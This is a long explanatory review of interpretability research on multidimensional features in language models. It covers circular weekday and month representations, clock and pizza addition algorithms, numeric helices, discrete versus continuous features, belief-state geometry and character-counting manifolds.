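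Huang and Hahn argue that a network can superpose mutually exclusive values with only slight interference, because no two are ever present at once. They trained a toy network to store two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, with at most one feature per group present at a time. The network packed each group into five dimensions and kept the two groups at right angles. Their method finds such subspaces without knowing the features. It rotates the activations until each activation has a close neighbor within every subspace, and merges subspaces that still share too much information.

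They then tested the subspaces in GPT-2 small, on tasks whose circuits were already known. They replaced one subspace's part of an activation with its value from a different text and measured how strongly the effects concentrated in a few subspaces. A score of 0 means the effects were spread evenly. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation. This is good evidence that the variables have their own subspaces, but it doesn't show that a subspace is indivisible.

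In a note for Anthropic, Olah proposes continuity as the test instead. One can probably describe any multidimensional feature as a set of one-dimensional features that occur together, but the multidimensional description is more natural if the points in between mean something. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favors a single continuous feature. Seven isolated points would fail this test, as they fail the mixture formula. Engels and colleagues do not require continuity, but they note that it would lower the mixture index and report some signs of it in Mistral 7B. But continuity cannot settle every case, because a map of latitude and longitude is continuous and still separable.

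In an appendix, Engels and colleagues give a definition based on what the network does. It uses a set of prompts and some measure of the output, such as the model's top answer. A subspace is a *representation space* if, for every pair of prompts, replacing the first prompt's activation within that subspace with the second's produces the second prompt's output. The whole activation space trivially qualifies, so the definition uses the smallest subspace that does. If that subspace has more than one dimension, the representation is multidimensional.

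The intervention test can disagree with the statistical definition. A model might work out a place's country from its latitude and longitude. Giving Oslo the latitude of Nairobi would put it in Gabon, not Kenya, so an intervention meant to change the answer to Kenya has to replace both coordinates, even if they are independent in the data. If the task were to name the time zone and the model used only longitude, replacing one dimension would be enough. What counts as one feature then depends on the task instead of the distribution of texts. That seems more relevant to what the network computes with, but it still doesn't give one fixed list of features. Engels and colleagues preferred the statistical definition because an intervention needs a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to search for features without one.

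## Do language models compute with the circles found in them?

A statistical test can pick out a circle that a network never uses. Calendar questions are a better check, because a model that arranges the months on a circle could find the month four months after November by moving four places around it. Small transformers add by rotation, and Engels and colleagues suggested that language models may do the same. The best evidence so far, from Llama-3.1-8B, suggests that the model instead adds ordinary numbers and then converts the total to a month.

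### How a small transformer adds by rotation

On a clock face, 10 plus 3 is 1. This is addition modulo 12, in which a total that passes 12 starts again. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so hours can be added as angles. For 10 plus 3, 300 degrees plus 90 degrees is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this the *clock* algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

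Suppose a network stores each hour as the cosine and sine of its angle. Adding the two vectors doesn't work, because their sum points halfway between the two hours. The network needs two trigonometric identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Applied to 10 o'clock, (0.5, −0.87), and 3 o'clock, (0, 1), the angle-addition identities for cosine and sine give (0.87, 0.5), which is 1 o'clock. Both identities multiply a number from one input by a number from the other, so rotating one input by the other's angle needs a nonlinear step, even though the circle lies in an ordinary plane.

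In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how its weights do this. The first layer of weights turns each number a into the cosine and sine of wa, for a few frequencies w. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b). The output weights give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

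The network relies on five frequencies, which separate the right answer from wrong ones better than a single frequency would. With 113 numbers around one circle, the nearest wrong answers are only about 3 degrees from the right one and score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on others, and the right answer has a clearly higher total when the network adds up the scores.

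Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these circles. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the error sharply, while keeping only those five lowered the error by 70 percent. When they deleted the ten directions through which the MLP passes on the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than guessing.

But finding a circle doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. Zhong and colleagues trained a similar transformer to add modulo 59 with constant attention, which removes the easiest way to multiply the inputs. It also put the numbers on circles, but it used what they call the *pizza* algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, as does the midpoint of 11 and 2. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock, which is the correct sum for both pairs.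 *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the doubling as a form of numerical integration by the MLP's neurons. The method fails for opposite points such as 4 and 10, whose midpoint is the center of the circle, so the network combines several circles. On each circle, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the network's output scores, against 75 percent for the clock formula.

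### Changing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143 correctly.

They then tried to change the day a model started from by changing only its position on the circle. They fitted a plane in which the seven days form a circle, within the five main axes of variation at the weekday's token. For the prompt "Two days from Monday is", for example, they would move the activation to Thursday's point in that plane. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts, to remove other traces of Monday. If the circle is enough to identify the day, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

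The measure was the model's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one, averaged over 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions. In the early layers, moving the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing only the five main axes, but that comparison is not quite fair, because replacing only those axes left traces of Monday in the rest of the activation that could still affect the answer. All the interventions at this token lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

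The circle that Engels and colleagues had found by grouping SAE latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it gave a score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle fitted directly to the prompts (lower is better). At layer 6, the SAE circle gave −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect, so the SAE seems to have found a plane that is less specific to one layer. Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle, as Olah's definition of a linear feature requires.

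So the position on the circle is enough to determine which day these models start from. This doesn't show that they compute the answer by rotating that position around the circle, because a model that looked up a number for Thursday, added 2 and looked up the resulting day would respond to the intervention in the same way.

Engels and colleagues found a second circle in Mistral, for the answer, at the final token. It became clear only after they subtracted everything that depended on the starting day alone or on the number of days alone. They took it as a sign that the model might use a clock or pizza algorithm, but the circle could also form after the model has worked out the answer some other way. Mistral failed all seven prompts that added seven days to the starting day. This counts against rotation, because a full turn would lead back to the starting day, which is the correct answer.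 Seven prompts are not many, though, and the model may simply handle the number seven badly.

### Ordinary numbers on a helix

The evidence that language models use circles is stronger for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modeled the activation for a number a as a linear function of a itself and the cosine and sine of its angle on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and they also call the four-circle version a helix. On the circle with period 10, the number 37 is at the same position as 7, 17 and 27, so that circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

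To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted a version of the right number's activation. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer at the layer where it worked best. Inserting the complete activation raised the score by 8.34, and inserting the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21. The increase was 6.83 for the circles without the line, 6.13 for the first nine principal components, and only 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The helix is less complete for some other tasks. When GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, the principal components raised the score by 6.65, compared with 5.16 for the helix.

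Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds by the clock algorithm. Attention brings the helices for the two numbers to the final token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the total, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. However, they could not isolate the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require, so the central step remains a hypothesis. Their evidence for a helix of the total was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which they suspect also uses other methods.

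A model could add along a straight line instead only if the line were extremely precise. The best line through the numbers in GPT-J's activations fits with an R² of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for totals up to 100. GPT-J itself is right more than 80 percent of the time on those totals. A small error on the line is enough to reach the next number, while neighboring numbers on the circle with period 10 are 36 degrees apart.

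### Six months after August

None of the helix's periods matches the 7-day week or the 12-month year. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B still answers calendar questions with its ordinary addition, rather than with a separate mechanism for each cycle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then maps 14 to February.

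The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't answer month questions by rotating around a circle. If it did, passing December should not affect its accuracy. The model answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the number of months added was 12 or less, as in three months after June (6 + 3). Its accuracy fell to 68 percent for totals from 13 to 24, and to 31 percent for higher totals.

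Feucht and colleagues tried to find where the model does the calculation by looking for small subspaces of the final token's activation that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. Their method adjusts a set of directions until swapping the part of the activation that lies along them between two questions changes the answer as intended. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. They did the same for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

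Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either input succeeded in 93 to 99 percent of tests on the three calendar tasks. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer began to work. This MLP therefore appears to combine the two inputs. Plain addition showed the same pattern, although swapping a single input worked only a little over 60 percent of the time.

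At the month's own token, Feucht and colleagues found the familiar circle across the layers. At the final token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. This is weak evidence that no such circle exists earlier, because they searched only the five main axes of variation. Engels and colleagues had to subtract other information before they could see the answer's circle in Mistral.

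Transfers between tasks are much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that holds the answer to a month question and inserted it into an unrelated sum. For "six months after August", the model then output 14. Across the month questions, it output the predicted total, or that total plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and never a month. It also kept 3 and 15 apart. A circle of twelve months couldn't separate them, because both are March. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, the transfer still produced the right total in 63 percent of interventions, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". Many of the errors therefore seem to arise when the model converts the number to a month.

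Transfers also worked in the other direction. Inserting the total from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February. The model converted such totals into months about as accurately as it normally answers month questions, and into weekdays and hours at least 40 percent of the time. Feucht and colleagues fitted the subspaces to each task separately and did not train them to transfer between tasks. The transfers are therefore evidence against the objection that the method found directions that produce the desired answer but that the model doesn't normally rely on.

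The weekday results are harder to interpret. When Feucht and colleagues transferred weekday totals into sums, the outputs were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. But when they moved totals to chosen values, counting Saturday as day 0 worked best. They have no good explanation for this and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

### The circles that do the adding

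Feucht and colleagues next fitted probes to plain sums and found that the activation represents the total on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then applied the same probes, without refitting, to questions about months, weekdays and hours, and again found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which are different from the circle of months. The totals 2 and 14 both mean February, but they lie 72 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. The totals 4 and 14 coincide on that circle but are opposite each other on the circle with period 20.

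Changing the total's position on these circles changed the model's answers. "Four months after March" has a total of 7, so moving it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes worked well on average, but only when the circles were enlarged to ten times their normal radius. Even then, they largely failed on some questions, such as three months after January. The need for such a large radius suggests that the probes missed part of what later layers use.

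The neurons provide more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues picked out the neurons in layer 18's MLP whose output lies mostly or largely in the subspace for the total of a plain sum. There are 28 of them, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that MLP. When they applied the same selection to months, weekdays and hours, all but one of the neurons they found belonged to this set. They then set the activations of the 28 neurons to zero, or kept those 28 and set the rest of the MLP's neurons to zero:

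| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Sums of two numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the model's accuracy. Accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

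The neurons form groups, one for each period. Each neuron in a group adds a vector in the plane of that period's circle, scaled by the neuron's activation, and together the vectors point to the total. For "four hours after 18:00", the group with period 5 points to 2, because 22 is two more than a multiple of 5. The group with period 2 contains two neurons, and without them the model gives more weight to neighboring answers, such as the month before or after the correct one.

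These neurons may also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't locate in GPT-J. In Llama's type of MLP, every neuron computes two readings of the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this helps the model combine the two inputs.

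### Present, usable and used

A network can have a circle in its activations without using it for the task at hand. GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. It may use the circles for something else. The pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had six circles in its number vectors. Three of them were enough for 99.7 percent accuracy, while the other three gave only 16.7 percent on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the weaker three were useful early in training and then fell out of use.

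An experimenter can use a circle if moving an activation along it changes the output predictably. The weekday swaps in Mistral and the changes to Llama's totals both meet this standard. However, both interventions create activations that the models would not normally produce. One replaces most of the activation with an average, and the other makes the circles ten times larger. These experiments show that later layers can respond to the circle, but not how much those layers depend on it in an ordinary run.

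Showing that a network uses a circle requires identifying what depends on it. Nanda and colleagues did this most completely, by removing the circles from a small network and showing that little else mattered. There is good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B does the addition using circles with decimal periods. The month circle probably identifies the starting month instead. The evidence for this comes from swaps in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Those swaps don't show that the order of the months around the circle matters, because a lookup needs only twelve distinguishable points. The circle near the output might help convert 14 to February, or it might only result from that conversion, which Feucht and colleagues did not study.

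Engels and colleagues called the calendar circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. That description now looks too strong for Llama-3.1-8B, though Mistral might still work differently, because Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only addition questions. A total's position on the circle with period 10 takes two numbers to specify, so their result doesn't restore the older view that every feature is a single direction. But a researcher who looked only at the activations for month names would find the circle of twelve months and could miss the circles that the model uses to add.

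## Does a feature stand for a discrete property or a continuous variable?

The best evidence now favors seven separate states for the weekdays, although some other concepts do seem to vary continuously. A smooth circle through the days doesn't show that the model represents a continuous variable such as time, because the points between Monday and Tuesday may not represent anything. Similarly, a model that uses its circle of months only to look up the starting month in a question needs only twelve points on that circle.

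### Strength and value

In the linear sparse picture, a feature is a property that is present to some degree, so one number is enough to describe it. A variable such as temperature also has a value, which is different from the degree to which it is present. For example, a passage can be mainly about a temperature of 5 degrees, or it can mention 30 degrees in passing.

Suppose a model stored temperature along a single direction, as the value multiplied by the feature's strength. Then 20 degrees at strength 1 and 40 degrees at strength 0.5 would give the same activation, and no later layer could distinguish them. A temperature of 0 degrees would give the same activation as no temperature at all. A circle avoids this problem because the angle can store the value while the length stores the strength. One direction is enough only if the strength never varies, as in the network of Prieto and colleagues,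 where every input is a pair of cities.

Modell and colleagues cover both cases by defining a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. A simple property has one value, the weekdays have seven, and a period of history has a continuous range. If each value has its own direction and nearby values have nearby directions, the representation is connected in the same way as the set, so seven values give seven separate points and a continuous range gives an unbroken curve. The definition doesn't settle which set a model uses. For weekdays, it could be the seven names or the continuous time they divide.

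### What continuity requires

Researchers usually find a curve by averaging the activations for each value and fitting a smooth line through the averages. The line fills the gaps between averages whether or not the model ever uses the points there. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, Not a Ring*, 2026) therefore ask for evidence that some inputs naturally produce activations in the gaps, and that these activations affect the model's behavior as intermediate values would.

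Neither is enough alone. Unrelated words in a sentence can push an activation into a gap. Moving an activation gradually from Monday to Tuesday will always change the output from one to the other somehow, so this is evidence of a continuous variable only if the output in between matches a particular intermediate value.

Averages can also mislead. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. The variable could switch only to a neighboring state. A second model was trained on that text, and its average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order. However, its activations just after a switch still carried traces of the previous state. Because that state was always a neighbor, these traces alone would pull the averages into a ring. When Jerpelea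 used only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main axes of variation. A weaker ring remained in another plane, where the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

### The case for a continuous week

Engels and colleagues noticed that their plots showed nothing between neighboring days. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the weekday circle. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer to the next, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. They did not test whether these shifts affect the model's output.

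Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did intervene. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.89 when they measured the distances between activations in straight lines.

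They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the probability passed through the days in order, for example from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday, while along a straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbors. Outputs along the curve also stayed closer to the curve of normal outputs, at an average distance of 0.34 compared with 0.93 for straight lines. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the normal curve, and the paths they found resembled the activation curve (an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines).

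This is good evidence that steering along the curve works better than steering along a straight line, but weaker evidence that the points between days represent anything. Halfway between two days, the model divides its probability between their names, which could represent a time around midnight, uncertainty about the day, or neither.

### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve but intervened much earlier, at layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the activation at the weekday, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. As they moved the activation around the ring in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

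They also measured how much a tiny change to the layer 2 activation alters the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity extended inward and outward from the ring like spokes. Earlier work had found that activations from real text tend to lie where small changes have little effect, so Gupta and colleagues took the minima as a sign of seven discrete states. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign.

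The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. For changes along the ring, Llama-3.1-8B was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at them, and Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive. For all directions combined, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio was 1.34 along the ring and about 1 overall. Part of the pattern arises because the model's vocabulary has names for the days but not for points between them. When Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday names from the output, the effect shrank, but the seven peaks between the days remained.

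They then looked for what the gaps might represent, starting with time of day. They gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and found the same shifts as Engels and colleagues, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If a full day corresponded to a seventh of the circle, 6.3 degrees would be about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation due to the hour (99.8 percent) lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

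The model represents the hour along a direction outside the ring. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along the outside direction, which separates "late" from "early", moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This comparison is the strongest evidence against reading the ring as a clock, because it shows that the model could respond to a change of that size.

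Uncertainty was the other candidate. Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" favored each day. As the two days became more equal, the activations moved toward the center of the ring along one day's spoke, instead of around the ring toward the other day. With an even split, they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the center than when the sentence named one day with certainty. A flight that leaves "sometimes" on each of two days isn't really uncertain, but the pattern also held for wordings such as "perhaps" and for stated percentages. The evidence is better for days two or three apart, because the two groups of activations for neighboring days were too close to separate cleanly.

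Finally, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 short excerpts from web text, each ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, so many seemed to fall in the gaps between days. To find out why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift that the earlier text causes in all seven days alike, but it would preserve a rotation around the ring. The spread fell to 0.23 times the radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. The test can't detect the effect of a time that comes after the day, as in "Monday evening", because a language model's activation at "Monday" doesn't depend on later words.

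### Why the layer matters

The smooth and step-like results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues found both in Llama using the questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the weekday in the question at layer 2 produced a step-like change, while steering the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth one.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so few remain after layer 28 to alter the result. The output weights score each word by taking its dot product with the activation, so moving gradually from Tuesday's activation to Wednesday's changes both scores gradually. This would happen even if the model never produced the activations in between. After an edit at layer 2, however, later layers can move an intermediate point toward one day or the other.

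The two experiments also changed different things. At layer 2 the activation holds the day named in the question, while at layer 28 the last position holds the answer. Llama seems to compute that answer by ordinary addition and then convert the total to a day. A smooth circle of answers is therefore weak evidence of how the model represents the starting day.

At layer 2, the activation still depends heavily on which of only seven words the model has just read, and a continuous variable might form later. But Gupta and colleagues tested the predicted hour at every layer from 2 to 28, so the choice of layer can't explain why the ring had no effect in that test.

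### Beliefs and other continuous quantities

A model's uncertainty about a discrete fact can itself be continuous. A *hidden Markov model* is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best way to predict the next one is to keep track of the probability of each state. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*. After a symbol x, the belief b becomes

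b′ = bT(x) ÷ (sum of the entries of bT(x)),

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x.

A process called Mess3 has three states, each with its own letter: A, B or C. In one version, it stays in its state 90 percent of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits the letter of its new state 85 percent of the time and each of the other letters 7.5 percent of the time. An observer who starts with no information and sees A should assign the states probabilities of 85, 7.5 and 7.5 percent. After a second A, the first probability rises to about 97 percent. If the second letter is B, the probabilities are about 36, 59 and 5 percent. Each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Longer strings of letters produce more points, and together these points form a fractal.

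Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on strings from Mess3. They used linear regression to find a plane in its activations that reproduced the fractal. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which string. The same theory can also predict a discrete set of beliefs. Another process they studied has only 36 possible beliefs, and their activations formed separate clusters.

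Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this plane. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars* by moving the same network's belief in 20 small steps. Ordinary regression gave directions that read the belief almost perfectly, but moving the activation along them barely changed the output. A regression that penalizes large weights read the belief less accurately, but moving the activation along its directions changed the predictions mostly as the theory required. This test is stricter than checking for a smooth change, because the theory gives the correct prediction for every intermediate belief. However, they edited the activation at the very end of the network, where a smooth response is easy to get.

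Large language models also form such beliefs from examples in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models long strings from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Editing the activations to encode a different belief shifted the predictions to match it, most effectively in the last third of the layers. After edits to earlier layers, later layers sometimes restored the original prediction. However, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the belief well, but even replacing the whole activation failed to steer the output.

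These beliefs differ from what Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays. When Llama's probabilities were split evenly between Monday and Wednesday, its activations stayed near Monday's spoke or Wednesday's. If Llama stored the probabilities of the seven days linearly, the activations would have been midway between the two days' points, in the direction of Tuesday.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3.2-1B represents a continuous variable, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave the model lists of whole numbers drawn from the distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations followed a smooth curve. They could also construct a good approximation of the probe for a mean of 350 from probes for other means, without training it, which would make no sense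 for discrete categories such as cats, dogs and horses.

In the last layer, they tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activation in a straight line toward the one for 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide, while moving it along the curve kept the width close to the original. The model itself doesn't always follow that curve. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its predicted distribution first became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

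Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted a curve to Llama 2 7B's activations for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Adding the curve's point for a chosen year to a work's activation made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of that year. The effect was greatest around layers 8 and 14 and vanished by layer 20, so the model still had many layers of computation left after the most successful edits. This is better evidence for a continuous variable than a smooth response near the output, although success varied considerably with the chosen year.

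### A test for each concept

Whether a feature is discrete or continuous can therefore differ from one concept to another, and even between layers of the same model. The following test would decide a particular case:

1. Give the model inputs with known intermediate values. Their individual activations, not just their averages, should lie between those of the neighboring values, by the right amount and by more than unrelated changes in wording would explain.
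2. Move an activation to an intermediate point while several layers of computation remain. The output should take the corresponding intermediate value, and an equally large change in an unrelated direction should not have the same effect.

A concept that passes both parts of the test is continuous at that layer. It is discrete if its activations cluster at a few values and the output changes in steps between them. The weekdays fail both parts when tested for time of day. Release years do fairly well, because Modell's data included works from throughout the period and the edits worked in the middle layers. However, the output was still a whole year.

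If the weekdays are seven separate states, a linear sparse dictionary can represent each with its own direction, and the circle describes only how those directions are arranged. A continuous variable has infinitely many values, so any dictionary of fixed directions can only approximate it.

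## Is a curve in activation space one object or many small features?

A dictionary of fixed directions can approximate a curve very closely, so we can't tell from good reconstruction alone which description matches the network. In the best-studied case, ten latents and one curve account for almost the same activations, but the curve gives a shorter explanation of how the model uses them. The other evidence researchers cite for curves, from retrained SAEs and steering experiments, is weaker than it first appears.

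### Counting the characters in a line

Lines in emails, source code and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, but its input is tokens, which don't include character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

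In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, the model should break the line, but "tin" would fit. The model therefore needs the character count, the line width, the difference between them and the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of ten million latents from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but covers several layers at once. Ten of the latents tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, and at most counts two latents are active. The latents resemble place cells in animal brains, which each respond to one location.

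Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95 percent of their variance. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

A linear probe can predict the count from these activations with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. The probe needs only one direction in which the count rises steadily, as height does on a spiral staircase, and it ignores how the curve turns in other directions. A straight line would also be a poor code for so many values. To keep neighboring counts equally far apart, the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the model's rescaling step would remove most of that difference.

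### Comparing two curves by rotating one

The model represents the line width on a similar curve at the tokens that contain line breaks, and it uses attention to compare the width with the current count. An attention head computes one vector at the current token and another at each earlier token, and attends most to the earlier tokens whose vectors have the largest dot product with the current token's vector.

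If the count and the width were single numbers, their dot product would be count times width, which keeps growing as the line gets longer. On a curve, the dot product can peak at a particular count. In a simplified example, both quantities lie on a unit circle, with 2 degrees per character. If the head first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the dot product is largest when the count is five characters below the width, for any width. For a width of 50, the dot product is 0.34 at a count of 10 and 0.99 at a count of 42.

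Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this with the real curves. A single head isn't enough, because its output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Several heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and their outputs add up to a new curve for the number of characters remaining. Late in the model, it represents this number and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

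To test whether the model uses the count's subspace, the researchers set those dimensions to zero at one early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at three early layers and the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the subspace, but they don't favor the curve over the ten latents, because both reconstruct nearly the same part of the activation.

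### One representation, two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues call the two descriptions dual. Apart from reconstruction error, the strengths of the ten latents determine a position on the curve, and vice versa. The computation inside an attention head can also be described in both ways, either as rotating a curve or as a list of how strongly each count latent interacts with each width latent. With ten latents for each quantity, the list has 100 entries, whereas the rotation needs little more than one offset per head. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax", meaning that the latent description may be true but is needlessly complicated.

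The researchers could find the curve only because they already had the latents. An earlier attempt with probes mostly failed because they did not know which quantities to look for or that the model stores the width only at line breaks. For other parts of the task, such as choosing the next word, they never found a geometric description and relied on latents throughout. The curve is therefore easier to use where someone already knows the variable and can measure it. Even there, the description that is easier for a researcher may not be the unit that the network uses.

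Modell gives a more exact version of the duality. Suppose a concept's value z contributes φ(z) to the activation, independently of everything else in the text. Modell proves that the curve can be written as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …,

where each u is a direction and the f's are the functions of z that a linear probe can predict best. For years, one such function might rise steadily while another peaks in the 1970s. The shape of the curve therefore determines which functions of the concept later layers can read with a dot product.

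But the functions can be rotated into one another without changing the curve. One rotation of the release-year functions in Llama 2 7B gives roughly one feature per decade, and other rotations describe the same curve equally well. A single curve therefore corresponds to infinitely many lists of features, which favors the curve as a description of the activations. However, a later neuron responds to one particular function, so the network's weights could single out one list even though the activations don't.

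### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, probes predicted the count with an R² of 0.79 to 0.87, and three dimensions captured at least 94 percent of the variance of the averages. The curve was much weaker in GPT-2 (R² of 0.36), and GPT-2 models predicted fewer than 20 percent of the line breaks. The curve's strength doesn't always match performance, though. Gemma 3 models predicted 64 to 75 percent of the breaks, but the probe's R² was only 0.49 in the 4B version.

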